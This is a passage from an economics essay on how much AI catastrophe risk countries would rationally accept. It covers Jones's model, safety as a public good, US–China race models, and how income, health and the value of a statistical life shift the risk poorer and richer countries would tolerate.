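Jones makes that assumption in his 2025 paper on safety spending. In his model, a representative person faces a one-off 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Since the inputs are guesses, he also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was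 very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The model has only one representative person, who pays all the costs and receives all the benefits, so it does not include foreigners. But a single country can be put into the same formula. Suppose the baseline figures describe the whole world, and a country with a quarter of its output and a quarter of its losses acts alone. The country's best spending is about 1.5% of its own GDP, compared with the planner's 15.8%, and nearly all the removable risk remains. The total risk is then about 0.99%, or one and a half times the planner's 0.67%. The multiple is well below four mainly because half of the risk is irreducible for both.

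The baseline figures could also describe the United States alone, because they use an American value of a statistical life. If so, 15.8% of GDP is what a selfish government would spend, and a global planner would want to spend more. On either reading, a selfish government has reason to spend something, but the amount depends heavily on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured.

### Safety as an underfunded public good

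The analysis so far assumes that only one country pays for safety. In the exponential model, adding other countries makes no difference unless they coordinate. A country that bears 25% of the losses stops spending when one more dollar would save it exactly one dollar. That dollar would save a country with 17% of the losses only 68 cents, so neither that country nor any with a smaller share contributes. The world therefore gets the level of safety that the country with the most to lose would choose alone, and the other countries benefit without paying.

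Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, describe the same problem among companies, which pay for safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefit. They also borrow economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group" of actors who gain enough from a public good to provide it even if nobody else helps. The United States may be in that position, which would guarantee some safety spending, but less than the world as a whole would want.

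Not all safety work adds up in the way the formula assumes. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- Some goods need contributions from many countries, such as common standards for testing models.
- Others need a single breakthrough, such as a method for proving that a system will behave as intended. One rich country could pay for it and everybody could use it.
- In a third group, the weakest effort decides the result. A careful developer gains little from its own precautions if a careless rival builds the same system.

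Safety research can also make AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of studying what happens inside a model, which helps people supervise it and may also help them build a more powerful one. A company can profit from selling a more reliable product, so it may spend more on reliability than the formula predicts. But a government may refuse to share such research with a rival, and then the research is no longer a global public good. Shutdown mechanisms and procedures for reporting incidents are easier to share, but they earn companies less.

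One political objection is that treating safety as a public good could make it seem like everyone's responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues warn that this could weaken the accountability of the few companies and states that create the danger. The formula supports their warning because it shows only that outside countries would benefit from more safety, not that they should pay for it. Fishermen downstream of a factory would similarly benefit if it filtered its waste, but that doesn't mean they should pay for the filters.

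Figures on spending are old and incomplete. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and another that about 400 people were working on alignment in 2022. Spending has surely risen a lot since. But Jones finds that spending 1% of American GDP, roughly $290 billion a year, is worthwhile in most of his simulations. A thousandfold increase since 2020 would have brought spending to about $50 billion, or about a sixth of that.

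### Gains that spill abroad

When a developer country's products make foreigners better off, its own share of the gain falls, and so does the risk it would accept. In the illustration, if cheap or free models reduced the developer's share of the gain from 60% to 25%, its cutoff would fall from 2.4% to the planner's 1%. If its share fell further, it would accept less risk than the planner would. A binding promise to share profits with other countries would have the same effect as these spillovers. Neither would raise safety spending, which depends on the developer's share of the loss.

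If the main benefit of AI were medical advances that lengthened lives evenly across the world's people, each country would have about the same share of the gains as of the deaths from a catastrophe. A selfish American government and a planner who counted all lives equally would then agree on the cutoff for acceptable risk. That cutoff might be very high, since halving the death rate raises it to 29% in Jones's model.

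### Altruism

Most governments care at least a little about foreigners. If the developer country in the illustration weighs foreigners' gains and losses at a tenth of its own, its cutoff drops from 2.4% to just under 2%, and it leaves about three times as much risk as the planner would, instead of four times. Even this small weight matters because the rest of the world is so large. For a country with only 4% of the losses, the same weight reduces the multiple from 25 to about 7.

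People may also object more to killing foreigners than to leaving them poorer. A developer that put a weight of a little under one half on foreign losses, and none on foreign gains, would choose the same cutoff as the planner. It is hard to say how much weight governments give to foreigners, and the weight can change with an election, as it has when American administrations decided whether to count climate damage abroad in the cost of carbon. Concern for future generations raises the loss for both the planner and the developer, so both become more careful, but the developer still accepts four times as much risk as the planner.

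### Leaders with interests of their own

Presidents, ministers and chief executives make a country's decisions. Suppose a leader expects to gain three times as much from AI as the average citizen, relative to what each would lose in a catastrophe. With the same illustrative shares as before, this leader's cutoff is nearly 7%, against 2.4% for a leader with average interests. The extra gain could be money, a place in history or victory in the next election.

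Attitudes to risk may matter even more. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the decision could fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies whose careers show unusually little fear of existential risk. In Jones's table, lowering gamma from 2 to about 1 raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 35%, a much larger change than unequal shares produce in the illustration. But personal interests can also make a leader more careful than the country. A minister who would be blamed for an accident, but get little credit for a cure ten years later, has good reason to delay.

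### Catastrophes short of extinction

Jones notes that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same. In the model, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is therefore a tenth as bad as extinction. In the illustration, the planner's cutoff for such a catastrophe is about 9% and the developer's is about 20%. Many people think extinction is much worse than the model implies, because it also ends humanity's future. If they are right, everyone's cutoff for extinction should be lower, but the cutoff for smaller disasters would not change.

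The developer country's share of the loss can also change in smaller disasters. If an engineered pandemic did most of its damage in countries with weak health systems, the developer country might bear 10% of the loss instead of 25%. It would then accept ten times as much of that risk as the planner would. If a war did half of its damage in the developer country, that country would accept only twice as much of the risk as the planner. A selfish government therefore has reason to spend its safety money on the dangers that would hurt its own citizens most, such as attacks on its power grid, and to neglect those whose victims would mostly live elsewhere.

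## How rivalry between two developer countries changes the risk others bear

A country that decides alone compares having AI with not having it, but a country with a rival must also consider that if it holds back, the rival may go ahead and dominate it. Take the selfish American cutoff of 4.9% from Jones's model and suppose, for illustration, that losing the race would harm the United States as much as winning would benefit it. If holding back meant certain defeat by a rival whose AI turned out to be safe, the cutoff would double to 9.8%. A catastrophe would harm Brazil or Nigeria as much as before, but the United States would be willing to expose them to twice the risk.

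### How a race wears down safety

Testing a model, fixing the problems found and releasing it in stages take time, and they use staff and chips that could make the model more capable. A competitor that skips some of this work therefore moves faster. If second place is worth much less than first, a competitor may accept a little extra danger for a better chance of winning. Its rival reasons the same way and skips some of the work too, which cancels the first competitor's advantage and gives it a reason to cut further. Both end up less safe and in about the same relative position as when they started.

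*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of this process. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up. Having more teams, or more enmity between them, raises the danger, especially if taking risks improves a team's chances more than skill does. Less obviously, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another, because a team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

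*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies similar reasoning to states. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes its model as a cross between a nuclear arms race, in which states weigh power against catastrophe, and a patent race, in which the first to finish has the advantage. In the model, the country that is behind usually does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but it can do so while still behind if the two are bitter enemies and it is fairly capable.

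*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that rivalry affects risk-taking. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain these decisions. Because no lives were at stake, the experiment is better evidence that people react to rivals than of how much danger a government would accept.

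### When two rivals would both pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two selfish states would stop of their own accord. Each state can race or pause. A pause is a temporary halt to make the technology as safe as possible, and one of the two still wins in the end. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after looking at expert surveys, but it remains an assumption. The outcome depends on four variables:

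- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI (C) is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) measures how unreliably a lead in capability turns into victory.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following results for a winner-takes-all race between evenly matched rivals when σ is 0.1. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If both race, each has a 50% chance again, so neither gains an advantage, but together they expose the world to a 15% risk of catastrophe.

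| Outcome | What the two states do | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, whatever they expect of each other | Below 1.6, if level |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races | 1.6 to 8.9, if level |
| Safe harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other | Above 8.9, if level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 1.0 to 3.7, if the leader would win 90% of the time when both pause |

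Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier, because rushing then improves a state's chances less. If σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the thresholds for evenly matched rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize also makes a pause easier. If W is 0.7 instead of 1 and σ stays at 0.1, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

C depends on both how bad a catastrophe would be and how much a government fears losing the race. Jones's 4.9% cutoff implies that extinction is about 19 times as bad as AI is good. If losing would leave a country no worse off than having no AI, C is about 19 and both sides pause. If its leaders think losing would be a tenth as bad as extinction, C is about 6 and the outcome depends on whether the two sides trust each other. If they think it would be 40% as bad, C is about 1.3 and both race. Two governments that fully accept the danger of AI may therefore still race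 because each fears losing to the other.

The model makes a pause look easier than it is because it leaves out the medicines and economic growth that a long pause would delay. In the model, if both sides pause, each keeps its chance of winning and the risk disappears, so both always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

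Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing the open letters, safety summits and new public institutes since 2023. The trend in Washington is less clear. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### When shared ruin does not deter

Economists normally expect people to delay an investment that they can't undo and that may go badly wrong. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines why rivals might go ahead anyway. Let V be the value of the AI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each rival in a catastrophe and I the cost of building it. S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, the rival that does not deploy first. The leader and the follower can then expect:

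leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), leading is better whenever πV is greater than I. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, and a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In Tan's race, waiting offers no protection, since the rival's AI would cause the same catastrophe.

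For illustration, let the chance of safety be 90%, D be 200 and I be 5. The rivals start racing once the AI is worth about 5.6, but the leader breaks even only when the AI is worth 28, and the two countries together only when it is worth 50. If D doubles to 400, these break-even points rise to 50 and 94, but the race still starts at 5.6. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which a country deploys first even though it expects a loss. This range grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

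Tan's result seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, who find that both sides pause if the catastrophe would be bad enough. The two models differ on whether pausing lowers the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a state that pauses might still win, and its AI would then be safe. Tan assumes that somebody will deploy AI at the same risk, so each country chooses only whether to be first. He says this describes a race already under way, and accepts that a different model may fit the period before it starts. If one country's restraint can still change what the other does, D affects the decision again and Tan's result no longer holds.

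Fear can even speed up the race. Each country may believe that its own AI is safer than its rival's, though at most one can be right. If a country thinks the difference is five percentage points, going first is worth an extra 10 to it in the example, and this "saviour premium" grows in proportion to D.

Tan finds two ways to remove the suicide region. One is to share the prize. In the example, a 44% share for the follower is enough to stop the rivals deploying before it is worthwhile for the pair, and an equal split removes the incentive to race. The other is liability that falls only on the country that deploys. That country would put down a deposit in advance and lose it if it deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm followed. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice D. Tan concedes that no company or state could raise that much, although a smaller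 deposit would help somewhat.

Inspection gives weaker protection. It can let the leader take its time by showing that the rival is years away, but a laggard that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Tan thinks a limited disaster would not stop the race either, unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The disaster would convince them that D is large, but D does not affect who wants to go first.

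*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the laggard is neither too far behind nor too close.

### Adding the losses of outside countries

Both models leave out the losses of countries outside the race. Tan compares the race with what a "social planner" would choose, but this planner adds up only the two rivals' losses. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a catastrophe ruins everyone, but only the racing states have payoffs. This is reasonable for predicting what the rivals will do, but it makes the models of little use for judging whether those actions are good for the world.

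An example with illustrative numbers shows what difference the omission makes. Two rivals compete to build an AI, which would cost the winner 5 and bring it a prize worth 100. Each rival would lose 200 in a catastrophe. All other countries together would gain 20 if the AI is safe and lose 1,000 if it isn't. If both rivals pause, everyone gets zero.

| Risk of catastrophe | Gain from leading rather than following | Expected total for the two rivals | Expected total for the world |
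|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | +70 | +39 |
| 10% | 85 | +45 | −37 |
| 25% | 70 | −30 | −265 |

At a risk of 10%, each rival has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 22.5. Both therefore prefer the race to a mutual pause, even if they trust each other completely. The rest of the world expects to lose 82, which is more than the rivals' combined gain of 45, so a mutual pause would be better for the world as a whole. The rivals' preference conflicts with the world's interest in this way at any risk between about 8% and 19%. Above 19%, the rivals would also be better off if both paused, but each would still rather lead than follow until the risk reached 95%.

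When the risk is above 19%, the rivals have a common interest in stopping, and better communication between them would help. Between 8% and 19% they have no such interest, so a treaty that served only the two of them would let the race continue. The outside countries could in principle pay the rivals 45 to stop and still come out ahead, but the people in danger would then be paying those who endanger them.

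The result depends on how much outside countries gain. In the example, the rivals bear 29% of the world's losses, a figure between the combined American and Chinese shares of population (21%) and output (42%), but outside countries receive only a sixth of the gains. If they received more than about 38%, the race at a 10% risk would be good for the world. Their estimated share is 35% to 65% when several companies compete and access stays open, so the result holds only if the winner of the race keeps most of the benefits. Fear of such a winner also drives the race.

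### If one side holds back alone

A common objection to restraint by one country is that the work moves to its rival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if one of two evenly matched rivals pauses alone, the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the other wins 82% of the time. Roussel and colleagues also report an example that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used to support this objection. In September 2025, a month before public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build it, with investments of more than $53 billion.

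Supporters of an American lead add that it matters who wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rival could "cash in" part of its lead to spend time on safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. On this view, America's allies gain protection and avoid Chinese domination, so American restraint would harm them too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises this reasoning and traces part of it to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. He held that a clear imbalance of power keeps the peace because the stronger side does not need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to.

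One country's lead in AI development makes the world safer only if that country uses the lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right goals. They also doubt that China would stand by while the United States built it.

When one country pauses, how much work moves to its rival depends on what the rival would have done anyway. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China's government is racing to superintelligence, though it might start if it believed the United States was racing. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which a country in a desperate race would be unlikely to do. Alibaba's plan shows that a Chinese company aims to build superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence of the government's intentions.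 A country that pauses can also share its safety research with its rival. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead. An American government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. For other countries, however, American restraint would cut the risk of a worldwide loss of control from 10% to 2% if China were as likely as the United States to keep control of the system. Restraint would leave that risk unchanged only if China had a 50% chance of losing control.

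An ally of the United States may also fear Chinese dominance. Leaving aside the other benefits of AI, an ally that expects no harm from American dominance should want the United States to go ahead only if it thinks Chinese dominance would be at least 44% as bad as extinction. Some people in Taiwan might think so, but it is hard to see why many people in Brazil would.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

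In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had stopped. In a *trust dilemma*, each side wants to stop if the other stops, and races only because it fears the other will race. Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own assumptions that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

Their argument starts from the claim that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The rival might hold off if it could keep up by stealing the results, but then the owner would have no decisive lead. A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when control is hardest, and an AI that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. Even if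 a democracy won the race and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it could overthrow that democracy. A government that understood this would not want to race if its rival did not.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table reverses these last two payoffs, which doesn't fit the argument in the text.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. So inspections would not need to be perfect, and Katzke and Futerman expect the huge data centres involved to be hard to hide.

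The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If racing alone brought 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it brought 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Governments may also disagree about the payoffs. A government that listens to sceptics about loss of control may think racing alone is worth 12, in which case its rival cannot safely hold back, however worried that rival is about catastrophe. US–China talks could narrow such differences, but only if the two sides discuss how likely they think a catastrophe is as well as what they intend to do.

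Even if Katzke and Futerman are right, their argument covers only what is good for the two rivals. An outside country faces the risk of catastrophe whichever of them wins, and may be unable to resist the winner's demands even if the AI is safe. Even a friendly winner might not treat it well, since the American directive of June 2026 applied to allies too.

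## How a country's income and health affect the risk it would accept

Most outside countries would bear a larger share of the losses from an AI catastrophe than they would receive of AI's gains, so they have a reason to accept less risk than a developer country. But many of them are poor, and extra income does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Jones concludes that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing than the rich to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article about his work published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR, says that poorer nations may tolerate more risk if AI greatly raises their own living standards.

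### Jones's formula for a poorer country

In Jones's model, the highest acceptable yearly risk of extinction is g/v, the growth that AI brings divided by the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Both can differ between countries. For any gamma above 1, Jones calculates v as

v = ū × c^(gamma − 1) − 1/(gamma − 1)

where c is a person's consumption, with the American average as 1, and ū is the ceiling on well-being. He chooses ū so that v is 6 for the average American. If gamma is 2, ū is 7 and the formula becomes

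v = 7c − 1

With growth of 10%, the American cutoff is 10/6, or about 1.7% a year. In a country with half of American consumption, v is 2.5 and the cutoff is 4%. People there would accept more than twice the risk for the same growth, because each extra percent of consumption improves their lives more.

Poorer countries may not get the same growth, however. If AI adds only one percentage point of growth in the country with half of American consumption, the highest risk that country would accept is 0.4%, less than a quarter of what the United States would accept. The poorer country is the more cautious of the two if its growth is below about 4.2%, or 42% of the American gain.

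This calibration does not work for very poor countries. Below about 29% of American consumption, or roughly $11,000 a year, v falls under 1. Jones notes that v should be at least 1, because people who die lose their consumption anyway, so a year of life must be worth at least a year's consumption to them. Below a seventh of American consumption, v is negative, which would mean that people are better off dead. In 2015, India's income per person was about a tenth of the American level and Malawi's about a fiftieth (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019, *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*), so the formula gives absurd answers for much of the world. A higher gamma makes the problem worse. At a gamma of 3, v is under 1 for any country below 48% of American consumption.

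### What people in poorer countries pay for safety

Another way to estimate v is to use research on the value of a statistical life (VSL). Dividing VSL by yearly income and by the years a person has left gives roughly v. The *income elasticity* of VSL is the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, VSL rises in proportion to income, so v is the same everywhere and the income effect disappears. If it is above 1, people in poor countries give up a smaller share of their income for safety and would accept more risk for the same growth.

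A low VSL is therefore not in itself a sign that people would gamble on AI. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimate a VSL of $45,000 in Burundi and $9.6 million in the United States. But Burundi's income per person is also more than 200 times lower, so on these figures people in both countries would give up the same share of income to avoid the same risk. (The estimates measure what people can afford to pay. How much their lives should count is a separate moral question.)

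In Jones's formula, the elasticity equals gamma plus 1/v. With a gamma of 2, it is about 2.2 at the American level of consumption and 2.4 at half that level. Most studies find a smaller elasticity. Viscusi and Masterman examined 953 estimates from 68 studies of the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. They found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1.1 in other countries, and recommended using 1.0 to transfer American values abroad. They also showed that an elasticity of 2.0 would imply a VSL of about $1,000 in the average low-income country, which is less than two years' income there and far too low for an adult with decades left to live.

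The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) could still be well above 1 among the very poor. Viscusi and Masterman found that it falls from 2.58 near the bottom of the range of VSL estimates to 0.35 near the top. This is only indirect evidence about poor countries, because only two of the 13 foreign countries in their data, India and Pakistan, were not rich.

Robinson and colleagues looked for studies in 172 countries that had been poor or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 usable studies covering 15 countries, none of which was still low-income. Compared with the American VSL, the 15 estimates they considered plausible implied elasticities between 1.1 and 2.6. The mean was 1.5, which they recommend as the default. However, they had discarded every result in which people in a poorer country seemed to value safety more, relative to income,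 than Americans do, which guaranteed that the remaining elasticities would all be above 1. They also discarded results with a VSL below 20 years' income. Including those would have raised the mean.

There is good reason to expect the income elasticity of people's willingness to pay for a lower risk of death to be above 1. The average American will pay nearly $1,000, or about 1.6% of a year's income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. With an elasticity of 1, the average Malawian would also pay 1.6%, or about $18. With an elasticity of 1.5, the Malawian would pay about $2.50. The lower figure seems more plausible for someone who struggles to buy food, but nobody has the data to check it.

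Newer work has not settled the matter. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* uses 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries, and most of its elasticities are at or slightly above 1. For low- and middle-income countries, they range from 1.16 to 2.14. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* suggests a default of 1, with a check at 1.5 for poorer countries and 0.5 for rich ones. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues calculated a VSL for 182 World Health Organization member states, but they too rely on extrapolation and call for more research in poorer countries.

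The table shows the yearly cutoff if AI brings 10% growth everywhere. The number in brackets is the break-even gain, the share of American growth at which a country would have the same cutoff as the United States. The table treats income and consumption as the same and uses a minimum of 1 for v. For a gamma of 1, Jones's formula is v = 6 + ln c.

| Income relative to the US | Elasticity of 1 | Jones's formula, gamma 1 | Elasticity of 1.5 | Jones's formula, gamma 2 |
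|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.7% (100%) | 1.7% (100%) | 1.7% (100%) | 1.7% (100%) |
| Half | 1.7% (100%) | 1.9% (88%) | 2.4% (71%) | 4.0% (42%) |
| A tenth | 1.7% (100%) | 2.7% (62%) | 5.3% (32%) | Formula fails |
| A fiftieth | 1.7% (100%) | 4.8% (35%) | 10% (17%) | Formula fails |

The cutoff also depends on how income is measured. India's income per person in 2015 was $6,060 after adjusting for its lower prices, but $1,600 at market exchange rates. With an elasticity of 1.5, using the second figure instead of the first raises India's cutoff from about 5% to about 10%.

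### A conflict between the two kinds of evidence

Hammitt (2017), in *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations*, proves that in the standard economic model the income elasticity of VSL must be larger than gamma. This is because gamma measures only how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and richer people also have more to lose by dying. An elasticity of 1 therefore requires a gamma below 1, but Hammitt reports that financial researchers typically estimate gamma at 2 or more from how people invest.

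A gamma of about 1 changes the American cutoff as well as the foreign ones, raising the one-off cutoff for the United States from 4.9% to 35%. Within this model, an elasticity of 1 supports the argument that poor countries are as cautious as the United States, but it also removes the main reason for thinking that the United States should be cautious.

One possible explanation is that countries differ in more than income. Hammitt mentions health care, family support and religion, any of which could hide the effect of income when researchers compare countries. Following one population over time avoids part of this problem. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* describes a survey in China that researchers repeated after 11 years. VSL had risen 25-fold, which implies an elasticity of 3 and is consistent with a gamma of 2 or more. At that elasticity, the rise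 in income would have cut the risk people accept for a given rate of growth to about an eighth. A fast-growing country could then become much more cautious within a decade or so. But this is a single survey, and the OECD notes that its elasticity is high compared with other studies.

### Better health as a reason to accept risk

AI could also lower the ordinary death rate. In Jones's simplest model, people care only about their total chance of dying, whether from disease or catastrophe. If AI cuts the yearly death rate by half a percentage point, they will accept an extra half point of yearly extinction risk, however rich or poor they are.

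When the whole risk comes at once, a country that received the new medicine but none of the new wealth would accept almost as much risk as one that received both. At a gamma of 2, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% without any extra growth gives the United States a cutoff of about 26%, compared with 29% when there is also 10% growth. Halving the death rate alone gives a cutoff of about 27% for a country with half of American consumption.

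Poor health alone makes people only slightly more willing to gamble. If the death rate were 2% instead of 1% and AI did not change it, the cutoff with 10% growth would rise only from 4.9% to 5.5%. Hammitt finds that, in theory, longer life expectancy and better health could each raise or lower VSL. For example, a longer life is worth more, but someone living on savings must make them last longer, which leaves less to spend on safety.

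How much AI would improve health matters more. Hammitt gives life expectancy at birth as about 77 years in the United States and 63 in Ethiopia. If AI raised both to 100 and had no effect on growth, Jones's formula, with v at 6 in both countries, would give a cutoff of about 13% for the United States and 23% for Ethiopia. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model unrealistically assumes that people face the same risk of death at every age.

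Ethiopia's higher cutoff depends on the treatments reaching Ethiopians. Effective combinations of HIV drugs appeared in 1996, but few patients in Africa received them until the following decade. Malaria and diarrhoea still kill many children although cheap treatments exist, so a treatment discovered by AI would not help much where the obstacle is a lack of clinics. AI could also improve access to care, for instance by advising nurses in places without doctors. But if the new treatments reached only rich countries, Ethiopia would face the same risk of extinction with no gain in health.

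These cutoffs are also high because the choice is between AI now and no AI at all. Jones points out that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. In the example, about 0.3% of Americans and 0.6% of Ethiopians would die during each year of waiting whom AI could have saved. A year's delay would be worthwhile for the United States if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.3 percentage points, and for Ethiopia if it cut the risk by more than about 0.6 points. So even a country that would accept a 23% risk when the only alternative is no AI should prefer to wait a year for a fairly small improvement in safety.

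The highest cutoffs are also open to doubt. Jones describes a world in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. A planner who adds up everyone's well-being and gives the future full weight would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in that world. Many people would refuse such a gamble because they care about humanity continuing as well as how long people live.

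### Which outside countries would be more cautious

In the IMF model of Cerutti and colleagues, AI raises GDP by half as large a percentage in low-income countries as in the United States. For a low-income country with a fiftieth of American income, the yearly cutoff in the table is then about 0.8% if the elasticity is 1, half the American level, and about 5% if it is 1.5, three times the American level. India is in a group of economies that gain about 56% as much as the United States, so at a tenth of American income its cutoff would be between about 0.9% and 2.9%. Income alone is therefore not enough to tell whether these countries should accept more or less risk than the United States.

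Access to AI matters as much as the elasticity. In the IMF scenario with restricted access, low-income countries gain less than a third as much as the United States. With gains that small, a country with a fiftieth of American income would still accept more risk than the United States if the elasticity is 1.5, but under Jones's formula with a gamma of 1 it would now accept slightly less. A country with no access and no gain from AI would have no reason to accept any risk, however poor it was.

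Averages can also hide conflicts within a country. If the elasticity is 1.5, someone with four times the average income would accept only half as much risk as the average citizen for the same percentage gain. The ministers and officials who represent a poor country abroad may therefore be more cautious than most of its people, though they may be less cautious if they expect to own shares in the new data centres.

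The case for greater caution is clearer in rich outside countries. Their people already live long and well, and the evidence from such countries suggests an elasticity below 1. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) puts it at about 0.55 for affluent countries, based on surveys of what people would pay for safety. An elasticity below 1 reverses the income effect, so people somewhat poorer than Americans give up a larger share of their income for safety. In the IMF model, the EU and Switzerland get 81% of the American growth gain. With that gain, two thirds of American income and an elasticity of 0.5, a European country's cutoff is about 1.1% a year, a third below the American one. Among outside countries, the rich ones may therefore have the strongest economic reason to want less risk, and they also have the most influence over developers.

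## Weighting gains and losses across rich and poor countries

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis values each gain or loss at what the people concerned would pay to have it or avoid it, and adds up the amounts. Poor people can pay less, so their losses count for less. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is proportional to income, one American death counts as much as about 55 Malawian deaths. This happens even if nobody believes that Malawians matter less. A global planner who compared the benefits of AI with the cost of a catastrophe in unweighted dollars would also count deaths in poor countries for less.

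### The dispute over the IPCC's 1995 report

This method caused a diplomatic row in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was preparing its second major report. In the chapter on the costs of warming, economists had valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poor ones, according to the journalist Fred Pearce (1995) in *Global row over value of human life*. India's environment minister called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory" in a letter to his counterparts around the world. At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the chapter's summary.

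The two sides did not divide neatly into rich and poor countries. The Independent reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, called the figures "ludicrous". The economists included R. K. Pachauri of India's Tata Energy Research Institute, according to India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995).

Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, said governments could conclude from the chapter that it was cheaper to do little. The chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of world output, and preventing the doubling would cost more than 2%. David Pearce, one of the economists, denied that the chapter was a case for inaction and refused to revise it. He said that a common value for all lives might be legitimate, but that using an average would hardly change the overall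 conclusions. He also said there was no scientific basis for using the rich countries' value everywhere.

Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, valued every life at $1.5 million and put the damage at between 12% and 130% of world output. They also argued that economists should ask how much compensation people would accept for bearing a risk, since a person's income does not limit the answer. That argument has some force when others impose the risk. But Meyer and Cooper also allowed for more warming, added deaths from malaria and malnutrition, and valued other kinds of damage at rich-country rates, so their total does not isolate the effect of valuing lives equally.

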